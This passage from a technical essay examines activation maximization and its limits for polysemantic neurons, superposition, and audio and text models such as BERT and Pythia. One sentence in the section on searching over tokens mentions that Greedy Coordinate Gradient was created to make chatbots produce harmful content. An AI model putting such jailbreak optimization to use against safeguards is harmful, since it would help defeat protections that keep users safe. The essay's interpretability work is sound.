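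Matching a layer's activations is a different task from maximizing one neuron. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that outputs x₁ + x₂. It outputs 4 for both the real input (3, 1) and the input (−10, 14), so the second is a metamer of the first. Among inputs of length 1, the optimal input is about (0.71, 0.71). The metamer shows that the difference between the two values doesn't affect the neuron's output, while the optimal input shows what raises it. A neuron with strange metamers can therefore have a sensible optimal input, and the listening results don't prove that optimized sounds must be unrecognisable.

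Metamers show that a sound can produce natural activations without sounding natural. This is a problem for D, the measure Mishra and colleagues used to choose their settings. Metamers of the 50 recordings that most excite a neuron, matched at a late layer, would score almost perfectly on D even if people heard only noise.

Metamers may be strange because each network ignores different things. In the 2023 study, people recognised a network's metamers more often when other networks recognised them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses this by matching an image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. The resulting images can look natural and recognisable even when they match late layers.

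The same approach might work for sound. A researcher could optimize one recording to make several speech recognisers output the same word. But this requires corresponding neurons in every network, which are straightforward to find in the output layer and much harder to find in hidden layers. The recording would also reflect what the networks have in common, so someone looking for a fault in one recogniser would miss the peculiarities they wanted to find.

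### Recent work on audio networks

Optimized sound was still not an established tool in 2023. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) studied a speech recogniser using real clips and acknowledged that this could bias the findings towards the chosen dataset. EllenaR listed a working optimization method for audio as future work.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 study audio networks without computing an optimal sound. *AR&D* (2026) finds real clips that represent a feature and summarises captions of them. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features in the speech networks Whisper and HuBERT. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) relates such features to pitch,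 loudness and timbre in networks that generate music.

If a network produces sound, researchers can also listen to a feature by steering, which means changing the network's internal activations and hearing how the output changes. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) applies steering to music generators that gradually turn noise into sound, and describes the interpretation of these models as "largely underexplored". Steering does not require a separate generator or vocoder, but it shows how a feature affects the output rather than which input activates it.

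## Why one optimal input cannot describe a polysemantic neuron

A better prior can make an optimal input look or sound more natural, but the result is still a single input, and the neuron may respond almost as strongly to very different ones. A single input is most misleading for polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

### What a maximum guarantees

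An optimal input almost always exists. The activation in an ordinary network is a continuous function of the input, meaning that it never jumps. Such a function always reaches a highest value when the inputs have a fixed length, or when each pixel has a minimum and a maximum. If x* is the input where this happens, then

a(x) ≤ a(x*) for every allowed input x.

"Optimal" means only that no other input produces a stronger response. A completely different input could still reach 99% of the maximum.

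As with the two pronunciations of "a", what the optimum shows depends on how the neuron combines its patterns. Let u and v be perpendicular patterns of length 1, perhaps a cat's face and the front of a car, and consider only inputs of length 1. Suppose that a neuron adds its responses to the two:

a(x) = u·x + 0.9 v·x.

A linear neuron with weights w = u + 0.9v responds to both a cat (u) and a car (v), where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The length of w is √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35, so the optimal unit-length input is w/1.35, or about 0.74u + 0.67v. This blend of cat and car gives an activation of 1.35, compared with 1.0 for the cat alone and 0.9 for the car alone.

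As with any linear neuron, the optimal input and its activation determine the response to every other input. But a viewer can't tell which patterns were combined in the optimum, because many pairs of patterns add up to the same weight vector w. A neuron that detected a single object, half cat and half car, could have the same optimum. Only real photographs can show that cats and cars usually appear separately.

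Now suppose that the neuron outputs whichever response is larger:

a(x) = the larger of u·x and 0.9 v·x.

The optimum is now u, with an activation of 1, and v doesn't appear in it, even if v causes most of the neuron's real activations. If 950 of the 1,000 photographs that activate the neuron above 0.8 show cars and 50 show cats, the optimum is still a cat, because the objective doesn't depend on how often an input occurs.

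Repeating the loop from random starts would help in this case. As the input turns from u to v, the activation falls from 1 to 0.67 and then rises to 0.9, so v is a separate local maximum. With small steps, half of all random starts lead to u and half to v. The researcher would find both patterns only by keeping the weaker results as well as the best one. However, Nguyen and colleagues noted that different starts in real networks often end in similar images.

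A neuron sums weighted values from the previous layer, so if that layer detects cats and cars separately, we would expect the optimal input for a neuron that responds to both to blend them. Inhibition can prevent this. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in InceptionV1 in which detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other before a later neuron responds to either. In a simplified version, the detectors output l and r, and the later neuron computes ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l). A left-facing head with l = 1 and r = 0 gives 1, but an equal mixture gives 0, so the optimal input shows only one direction.

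A blend becomes harder to recognise as the number of patterns grows. If a neuron adds its responses to n perpendicular patterns with equal weights, the optimal input produces an activation of √n, and its cosine similarity to each pattern is 1/√n.

| Number of patterns | Activation at the optimum | Similarity to each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

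With 25 patterns, an input containing just one of them gives an activation of 1. The optimum gives an activation of 5 but hardly resembles any of the 25. This would fit Krug and Stober's suggestion that their speech neurons responded to too many patterns for the optimum to look natural. If the neuron took the largest of its responses instead of adding them up, the optimum would match one pattern and leave out the other 24.

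### Polysemantic and multifaceted neurons

The dog-head neuron is multifaceted because it responds to one concept in several forms, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated concepts. Usage varies, and the glossary by Olah and colleagues treats polysemantic neurons as a kind of multifaceted neuron.

The calculations above apply to both kinds, because u and v could be either two views of a dog or a cat and a car. Someone who sees only a left-facing dog head will probably still call the neuron a dog-head detector, which is correct. But if the optimal input shows only a cat, a viewer will call the cat-and-car neuron a cat detector and wrongly predict that it won't respond to any photograph of a car.

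This neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, whereas the later description by Olah and colleagues includes cat legs and no foxes. Both descriptions agree that the neuron responds to animals and cars, but they divide the animal part differently, so the number of meanings assigned to a neuron depends partly on who describes it.

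Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron detects some overlooked property shared by cats and cars, because the optimized images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not one subtle feature common to all of them. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The website reports that experiments of this kind on neurons like this one found responses only to cats and cars. That is good evidence against sleekness, but every other proposed common property needs its own test.

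*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron more strictly. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must affect the network's behaviour in connection with both. Under this definition, a neuron that responds to cars would not count as a car neuron if the rest of the network didn't use that response. An optimal input can't establish whether the network uses a response, because it only shows what activates the neuron.

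### Superposition as a possible cause

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found a possible example in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network already had a clean car detector, so the mixing was not simply a failure to separate the features.

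Three features can share two neurons as follows. Each row gives the values that one feature produces when it is present at full strength.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic because it responds equally to A and B. A later layer can still tell the features apart. To measure a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the value in that feature's row, adds the two products and replaces a negative sum with zero. When only A is present, the sum is about 1 for A and about −0.5 for both B and C, so the results for B and C become zero.

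The method fails when A and B occur together. The activations are then 0 and 1, and the later layer measures each feature at 0.5 instead of 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such errors interference. It finds that superposition works in small networks trained on artificial data when features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time.

Suppose that feature strengths can't be negative and that their squares must add up to 1. A or B alone then gives neuron 2 an activation of 0.5, while both at strength 0.71 give it an activation of 0.71. Activation maximization therefore produces an input containing both features, even though they can share the neuron only because they rarely occur together.

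A layer of n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n, according to AISafety.info. The website describes this as an upper limit that networks may not reach when they also have to compute with the features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

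A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so the cat-and-car neuron is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with individual neurons. If feature A produces the values (0.71, 0.71) in two neurons and feature B produces (0.71, −0.71), neuron 1 responds equally to both, even though there are only two features and they don't interfere. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes another route, citing a proof by Lecomte and co-workers that random starting weights can make a constant fraction of neurons polysemantic even when neurons outnumber features.

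### Clocks and cauliflowers

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a trained image network. The photographs that excite this channel most include both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the image they optimized for it with MACO contains pieces of both. MACO gives images realistic frequencies, but this evidently doesn't stop it from combining two objects. *VITAL* (2025) gives four more examples of MACO images for ResNet-50 neurons that activate strongly for unrelated concepts.

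To find polysemantic channels, Hesse and colleagues first looked for channels that matter to at least two classes of image. For each class, they then measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the candidate channel. These contributions should be similar across classes if the channel detects something the classes share, such as fur in two breeds of dog, and should differ if it detects two unrelated things. They called a channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was below 0.5. Channel 1660 scored 0.47, just below that threshold.

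They then split the channel into separate parts. As an illustration, suppose that it computes 2h₁ + 3h₂ + h₃, where h₁ matters for clocks, h₂ for cauliflowers and h₃ for both. The method creates three new channels:

- a clock channel, 2h₁ + h₃
- a cauliflower channel, 3h₂ + h₃
- a residual channel, h₃.

Adding the clock and cauliflower channels counts h₃ twice, so the network subtracts the residual channel once. This restores the original value and leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

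Hesse and colleagues compared the new activations with the original ones for all the channels they split in this layer, using images not used for the splitting. On images of the first class, the new channel for that class averaged 114% of the original activation and the other new channel averaged −21%. On images of the second class, the first-class channel averaged −9% and the second-class channel 125%. The new optimized images for channel 1660 mostly separated clocks from cauliflowers, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image.

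This is good evidence that the original picture mixed two separable responses. But the method works only for concepts that correspond to different class labels, and it found the two meanings by analysing labelled photographs. The researchers then used activation maximization to illustrate a division they had already made. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) also separates a neuron's meanings by the circuits that produce them. According to Hesse and colleagues, PURE sorts the neuron's responses without building new channels, which makes it difficult or impossible to compute an optimal input for each meaning.

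### Starting from different groups of photographs

If one neuron has several local maxima, starting the loop in different places may find more of them. *Feature Visualization* describes an approach by Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators that takes its starting points from real images. Their 2016 method, multifaceted visualization, works as follows:

1. Collect images that excite the neuron. For a hidden neuron, take the top 1,000 from a set of 50,000.
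2. Sort them into ten clusters according to the activations they produce in one layer.
3. Average 15 images from a cluster to get a blurred starting picture.
4. Run activation maximization from that picture, and repeat for the other clusters.

For the bell pepper output neuron, this produced images including a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. When the researchers started the loop from a mixture of two photographs from different clusters, the result usually showed one kind of image or the other, not a combination. The output neurons therefore seemed to behave more like the neuron that takes the larger response than the one that adds responses.

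Neurons in the fully connected hidden layers, where each neuron receives input from the entire previous layer, often behaved differently. One responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The loop kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of faces or cars. This would be expected if the neuron added its patterns linearly, because it would then have only one peak, and every starting point would lead there.

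But the researchers couldn't establish what the turtle neuron detects. It could be polysemantic and respond to several unrelated objects, or it could respond to one shape that people don't have a name for, a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles and appears in most of the pictures. The researchers tried two methods for marking the influential parts of real images, and neither settled the question. The ten clusters may also have been impure.

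Optimizing from different starting points can also miss inputs that the neuron responds to. The output neuron for ostriches responded strongly to some photographs of leopards and lizards, but when optimization started from groups of photographs without ostriches, it often still produced an image of an ostrich. This happens because ostriches activate the neuron more, but the resulting pictures leave out the mistakes that someone debugging the classifier would want to see.

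### Asking for different results

*Feature Visualization* proposes another remedy, optimizing several images at once with a diversity term that penalizes similarity between them. The term compares which channels are active together in each image, a measure borrowed from style transfer, rather than comparing pixels.

The diverse images suggested that one unit in layer mixed4a mainly detects fur texture, although its ordinary optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way. Real photographs broadly supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For the cat-and-car neuron, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars.

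A diversity term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the neuron. A simple version optimizes two inputs of length 1 and maximizes

a(x₁) + a(x₂) − μ × (similarity of x₁ and x₂, counted as zero if negative).

If a neuron outputs the larger of u·x and 0.9 v·x, two copies of u score 2 − μ, while u and v together score 1.9. The pair that includes v therefore scores higher once μ is above 0.1. If a neuron responds only to u and μ is 1, two copies of u score 1. But if z is a pattern to which the neuron doesn't respond, the inputs 0.71u + 0.71z and 0.71u − 0.71z have a similarity of 0 and score 1.41. The optimization therefore adds z to one input and subtracts it from the other, only to make them different.

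Lowering μ to 0.2 solves the problem for these two neurons. Two copies of u then score 1.8, which is higher than the invented pair, and u and v together still score 1.9. But if the neuron's response to v has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.9, u and v together score only 1.4. The invented pair scores 1.41 whatever the value of μ, so no value of μ makes the neuron's two real patterns the highest-scoring pair.

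The 2017 article acknowledges this danger, noting that unrelated eyes can appear in the images and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For example, the diverse images for a neuron that responds to many kinds of balls didn't clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Removing the added detail and measuring the activation again would expose a pattern like z, because the activation wouldn't drop.

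### Sampling many inputs

Instead of searching for the highest point, a researcher can draw random inputs and favour those with high activations. One way is to give each input x a probability proportional to

q(x) e^{βa(x)},

where q(x) is how common the input is in ordinary data and β controls how strongly the sampling favours high activations.

Suppose that in ordinary data 0.1% of inputs contain u and activate the neuron at 1, 2% contain v and activate it at 0.9, and the rest don't activate it. The samples then divide as follows:

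| β | Samples with u | Samples with v | Other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 88% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

At β = 10, the samples show both patterns and reflect that v is more common. As β grows, sampling turns into activation maximization and v disappears again.

Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, used a related method on networks that read DNA as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. They started from a real sequence and sampled others that produce similar activations in the second-to-last layer, rather than sampling inputs that excite one chosen neuron. These samples show what else the network treats like the original sequence, so they are closer to the metamers in the hearing studies than to optimal inputs.

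Their smallest example shows why several inputs can be necessary. They trained a network to put a pair of DNA letters in class 1 if exactly one of two statements is true: the first letter is A or T, or the second letter is G. Eight of the 16 possible pairs qualify. Six start with A or T and don't end in G, and the other two are CG and GG. If the network learns this rule, an optimal pair such as AC shows only one of the two ways to qualify.

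A careless summary of the samples can lose information that sampling gained. Across the eight pairs, the first letter is A or T six times and the second letter is G twice. AG doesn't qualify, because both statements are true of it, but someone who saw only these counts might expect it to. Finnegan and Song could plot the complete pairs in this example. For longer sequences, they plotted how often each letter occurred at each position, which can hide such combinations. They also added a separate measure for features that extend over the whole sequence.

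Sampling also needs a model of ordinary data, q(x), as its prior. For DNA, Finnegan and Song used a simple model based on how common G and C are in the genome. Photographs and speech need a far more complicated model, so it is again unclear how much of a result comes from the prior.

### Looking below the strongest responses

Real inputs can reveal several meanings of a neuron, but not if the researcher looks only at the very strongest examples. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most, on the assumption that a polysemantic unit's different concepts will appear among them. Sometimes they do. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the 50 strongest examples for each neuron and found a neuron that responded to people in some images and to brackets in others.

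The assumption fails if one concept fills the list of strongest examples. If 60 image regions containing concept u activate a neuron at 1, and 5,000 containing concept v activate it at 0.9, the 50 strongest examples all contain u. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reduces this risk for text by taking examples from several high percentiles of a feature's activations and clustering them by meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also clusters a language-model neuron's activations, then refines each description by checking it against the neuron. Both methods can find meanings missing from the very strongest examples.

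EllenaR reported this problem in the smallest version of the speech recogniser Whisper, using 10,000 two-second audio clips. For 40 of the first 50 neurons in one layer, EllenaR could name a sound, usually a phoneme, shared by the clips that activated the neuron most strongly.

Some of these neurons initially seemed to respond to one phoneme. When EllenaR also listened to clips with weaker activations, EllenaR found that neuron 1 responded to other phonemes too. The posted samples include "sh", "ch" and "j" for neuron 1, and "c" and "g" for neuron 3. EllenaR concluded that both neurons are polysemantic.

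The study shows that a person should listen to more than the strongest clips, but it doesn't establish that the sounds are unrelated. EllenaR's table, which is based on the strongest clips, already lists "j/ch/sh" for neuron 1. People make these three sounds in much the same part of the mouth, so a neuron that responds to all of them may detect one kind of sound with varying strength.

In November 2024, Sadov repeated the analysis in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*. The clips with the highest activations matched EllenaR's table. At lower activations, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr", but Sadov pointed out that these all sound somewhat like "j". The activation might reflect how likely the sound is to be "j", with a high activation meaning that it almost certainly is.

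On this account, a single optimal input could describe the neuron's positive responses fairly well. A linear neuron with the optimum "j" gives 0.6 for any sound whose similarity to that optimum is 0.6. A researcher could test this account by gradually changing a recording of "j" into "sh". The activation should fall steadily if the neuron detects one graded feature, but it may dip in the middle and rise again, as it did between u and v, if the neuron responds to two separate patterns. Neither study reports such a test.

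Sadov found the negative activations harder to explain. If positive values of neuron 0 indicate "m", the most negative values should indicate that "m" is absent, but these also occurred on "m". For neuron 1, negative values often appeared just before and after a strong positive one. Sadov considered this better evidence against the neuron representing one feature in a simple linear way than the mixture of phonemes was.

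There is a simpler possible explanation for the negative values. Sadov measured the activations after a function called GELU, which Whisper uses instead of ReLU. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative values into almost zero, but moderately negative values come out slightly negative. Its lowest possible output is about −0.17, when the value going in is about −0.75. Consider a neuron whose weighted sum rises and falls as a sound passes:

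| Moment | Weighted sum | Output after GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the sound | −3 | −0.004 |
| Start of the sound | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| Middle of the sound | 2 | 1.95 |
| End of the sound | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| Well after the sound | −3 | −0.004 |

The output is negative on both sides of the peak, although the neuron detects only one thing. The negative values that Sadov found around strong positive ones were between −0.17 and −0.15, close to the lowest value GELU can produce. The same effect could explain why the most negative values for neuron 0 occurred on "m", but it doesn't by itself explain why isolated negative values of neuron 1 tended to occur on "s" and occasionally on "r" or "t". Comparing the sums before GELU would show whether those sounds are the opposite of "j" or only moderately unlike it.

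Minimizing a neuron's output after GELU also finds an input with a weighted sum of about −0.75, where GELU is lowest, rather than the input most unlike the neuron's preferred sound. Minimizing the weighted sum itself avoids this.

### When every level of activation means something

For some neurons, a moderate activation can be as informative as a high one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured the activations of neurons in the language model Llama separately for different concepts. Each concept's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and these distributions overlapped only a little. If a neuron's activation is usually near 1 for texts about business and near 2 for texts about sport, a search for the maximum will lead towards sport or towards something that activates the neuron even more strongly. The search will miss business, even if the network uses activations near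 1 to recognise that topic.

The clearest case is regression, in which a network predicts a quantity instead of a category. Suppose an output neuron estimates a speaker's age from a recording. Its optimal input might sound like an extremely old person, or it might exaggerate whatever raises the estimate. Neither shows how the network distinguishes a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old. Adding the input with the lowest output shows the other end of the scale but not the middle.

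A researcher could instead look for an input that produces a chosen value t, by maximizing

−(a(x) − t)²,

and repeat this for ages of 20, 30, 40 and so on. If all the optimizations start from the same recording, the differences between the results might show what the network associates with a change in age.

Many inputs usually produce the same activation. For a linear neuron with weights of length 1, only one input of length 1 gives an activation of 1. Every input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights gives 0.5, and there are infinitely many of these when the input has three or more dimensions. The result of searching for an input with a chosen activation therefore depends even more on the starting point and the prior than the result of searching for the maximum does.

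## Text models: optimal inputs that match no word

Text can't be varied gradually, unlike photographs and sound. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but no series of words leads gradually from "green" to "red".

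The loop can still compute a gradient for an embedding, but following it leads away from real words. Suppose that "green" has the embedding (1, 0) and "red" has (0, 1), and that a neuron adds the first number to twice the second. The gradient is (1, 2), so a step of size 0.1 from "green" gives (1.1, 0.2). This vector raises the activation from 1 to 1.5, but it belongs to no word. The nearest word is still "green", so rounding to the nearest word after every step would keep returning the search to "green", and it would never reach "red", which has an activation of 2.

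In response, some researchers force the search to end on real words, while others leave the optimized vectors unchanged and check which words they resemble.

### Forcing the search to end on words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, worked with Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the model predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The researchers first optimized embeddings without requiring them to match real words, then replaced each one with the nearest real word. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to those words, and the resulting phrases activated the neurons less than phrases from real captions.

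Their better method uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. Each position in the phrase holds a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, and the loop adjusts the list of probabilities p that determines the blend. The weights in the blend are

softmax((log p + g) / τ),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. The noise has a special distribution, chosen so that picking the word with the largest weight is the same as drawing a word at random with the probabilities p.

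Lowering the temperature gradually turns the blend into a single word. Without the noise, three words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have those same weights at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the weights are about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0.1 the first word has 99.9%. The search can therefore move smoothly at the start and has nearly settled on real words by the end.

Poerner and colleagues compared the results with the most strongly activating five-word phrases in their collection of captions. For 160 output neurons in each half of the model, and for groups of hidden neurons, the Gumbel-softmax phrases produced significantly higher activations. For one neuron in the visual half, the best real phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The optimized phrase was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.5. (The misspelling comes from the captions.)

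Captions are mostly grammatical, so phrases taken from them contain words such as "a" and "and" whether or not the neuron needs them. Optimized phrases for the visual half rarely contained such words, which suggests that this half ignores them. Optimized phrases for the language half sometimes kept them, as in "under an" for the neuron that predicts "umbrella".

The neuron that predicts "race" shows another advantage of optimization. Its best real phrase mentioned only a horse, whereas its optimized phrase contained both "horseback" and "motocycles". Horse races and motorcycle races are both good reasons to predict "race", so this neuron is better described as multifaceted than polysemantic. No caption would contain this blend, as expected from a neuron that adds its patterns.

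These are useful clues, although "fangs" has no obvious connection to pizza. Poerner and colleagues assumed that a phrase represents a neuron better if it activates the neuron more. They didn't test whether these phrases help people understand the neurons.

### Where the method failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT, a much larger language model that Google published in 2018. They started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the chosen neuron most strongly. Since the search could change the words freely, it should have found an input that activated the neuron at least as strongly. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish. In other runs, the search failed to get back to its starting activation. Limiting the search to changing one word helped, but it still sometimes failed.

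When only one word could change, testing every token in the vocabulary showed what the search had missed. In one sentence, the best word was "hands", but the search had given it very little weight early on. As the temperature fell, only three word fragments remained as candidates, and none of them activated the neuron much.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let each token's embedding be a single number, with A at −1, B at 1 and C at 3. The neuron's activation is 1 at A, 1 at B and 3 at C, but it peaks at 5 at 0, where there is no token. An equal blend of the three tokens lies at 1. The activation rises from there towards 0, so the search shifts weight from C to A. When the temperature forces the search to select a single token, A has the most weight, and the activation drops to 1, although C would have given 3.

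Bäuerle and Wexler found a second problem with a neuron that responded strongly to the word "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. A gradient can lead to a peak only if the activation already rises nearby, so the search has almost nothing to follow when a neuron is this specialised.

The method worked better when they recorded a whole layer's activations for a real sentence and searched for an input that reproduced them, much as the hearing researchers did to make metamers. For early layers, this often recovered the original words. In some layers, it replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". A layer supplies hundreds of numbers for every token, which guide the search much more than a single neuron's activation does. The result shows that the code and the trick basically worked, and that the difficulty lay in maximizing individual neurons.

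### Accepting vectors that are not words

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, objected to forcing the optimized input vectors back to words, because the true optimum may lie between words or far from them. They let the vectors take any value and compared them with words only afterwards.

BERT's 12 layers each produce 768 numbers for a token, and Baeumel and colleagues treated each of these 9,216 numbers as a neuron. They randomly chose 77 neurons per layer, 924 in total. For each neuron, they optimized a single token for 5,000 steps without a regularizer, placing it between the fixed markers that begin and end every BERT input. They also tried all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary to find the one that activated each neuron most.

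| | Optimized vector | Best single word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Mean length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Mean cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The optimized vectors activated the neurons about 33 times as strongly as the best words did. They were only 1.29 times as long, so their length can't account for much of the difference.

The optimized vectors also resembled no word. Their average similarity to the nearest word was highest in the last layer, where it was only 0.159. For comparison, Baeumel and colleagues report that "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in the first layer, the three words nearest to its optimized vector were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

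A similarity of 0.124 is about what chance would produce. If 30,522 word vectors were scattered evenly in 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest one. BERT's word vectors are not scattered evenly, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the nearest words are meaningful.

### Two readings of the gap

Baeumel and colleagues mainly conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words. A word activates a neuron to only about 3% of the maximum it can reach, so they argue that naming the neuron after that word can't be faithful. In their discussion, they also allow that the search may have found adversarial inputs. Optimization without a regularizer also produces meaningless speckle from image classifiers, and researchers don't take this as evidence that those classifiers fail to detect dogs.

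The gap in activation doesn't show which of these readings is correct. For example, a neuron could output 1.3 for "sofa", 0 for every other word and 42 for some vector far from all words. The optimized vector would be the distant one, and the word nearest to it would probably have nothing to do with furniture. "Sofa" would reach only 3% of the maximum, yet the neuron would detect "sofa" perfectly among real words. The other 97% of its range would not affect how BERT processes text, because BERT never receives the distant vector.

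A better test would measure how selective each neuron is among real words. If a neuron's strongest responses were all to a few related words, a word would be a reasonable description of it, no matter how strongly it responded to an artificial vector. Finding each neuron's best word already required measuring its response to every word in the vocabulary, but the paper reports only the strongest response.

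Baeumel and colleagues say that early experiments with regularizers made the optimized vectors more similar to words. This fits the adversarial reading, but a penalty that pulls vectors towards words will make them more similar to words regardless of what the neuron encodes.

The inputs were also single tokens, so the experiment can't find neurons that respond to a phrase, a grammatical role or one meaning of an ambiguous word. BERT may have such neurons because it learned from running text. There is also no strong reason to expect any one of the 768 numbers to represent a word. They are weighted sums that BERT passes on without a function such as ReLU, so a feature could just as easily be spread over many of them. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested groups of these numbers.

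### Recovering a word from a group of neurons

They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand. For each word, they selected the neurons it excited most and searched for a vector that maximized the group's average activation. They ranked the neurons either by absolute activation or by relative activation, which is the activation divided by the highest that any word produces in that neuron. The table shows how often the target word was the word nearest to the resulting vector.

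| Neurons in the group | Absolute choice | Relative choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

With 250 neurons, the words nearest to the optimized input for "hilltop" were "hilltop" and "rooftop". When the method missed the target word, the nearest words were often random. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons, and that in the failed cases the neurons used didn't encode the word.

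They admit that their choice of neurons may seem circular, since they used the word to select the group and then recovered the word from it. A calculation shows that this procedure can recover a word even from neurons that encode no words. If we select, from 9,216 linear neurons with random weights, the 250 that a given word excites most, each one's weights will point slightly towards the word. Adding the weights together multiplies the part they share by 250, but the random remainder by only about 16, the square root of 250. The optimal input for the group then has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the word, far higher than its similarity to any unrelated word.

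A 67% success rate is therefore not evidence that the 250 neurons jointly encode the word, though it does show that the optimization works in BERT when the target is well defined, which was part of the purpose. The failure with ten neurons is equally hard to interpret, because ten random linear neurons would give a similarity of about 0.36. BERT's result of around 0.01 may reflect the irregular path from input to neuron more than the number of neurons a word needs. Repeating the test on an untrained BERT would show how much of the 67% depends on training.

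### Searching over tokens directly

Later methods avoid blends by swapping tokens in real text. Most build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and co-workers published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots produce harmful content. GCG uses the gradient to predict how much each possible swap would raise the activation. It samples from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each new text and keeps the one with the highest activation. A wrong prediction wastes time, but the input is always text. The resulting texts are usually gibberish, though, full of fragments, punctuation and mixed languages.

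Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

a(t) − λ × H(t),

where a(t) is the neuron's activation for the text t. H(t) is the text's average cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy is ln 40, or about 3.7, which is typical of real passages of 12 tokens. Researchers often report this as a perplexity of 40.

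No single value of λ suits every neuron, so EPO improves eight texts at once, each with a different λ. The researcher gets a range from fluent to strongly activating. Three of the results for a neuron in layer 12 of the language model Pythia-12B show the trade:

| Activation | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 57 | KESTON has not escaped entirely un |
| 6.00 | 642 | TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un |
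| 6.78 | 14,559 | WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un |

The last text scores higher than the first when λ is 0.1 (5.82 against 4.21) but lower when λ is 1 (−2.81 against 0.56). The features that all three texts share are more informative than any single text. They all include "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", so the neuron may respond when a word such as "unscathed" is about to follow.

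### Exciting a neuron or explaining it

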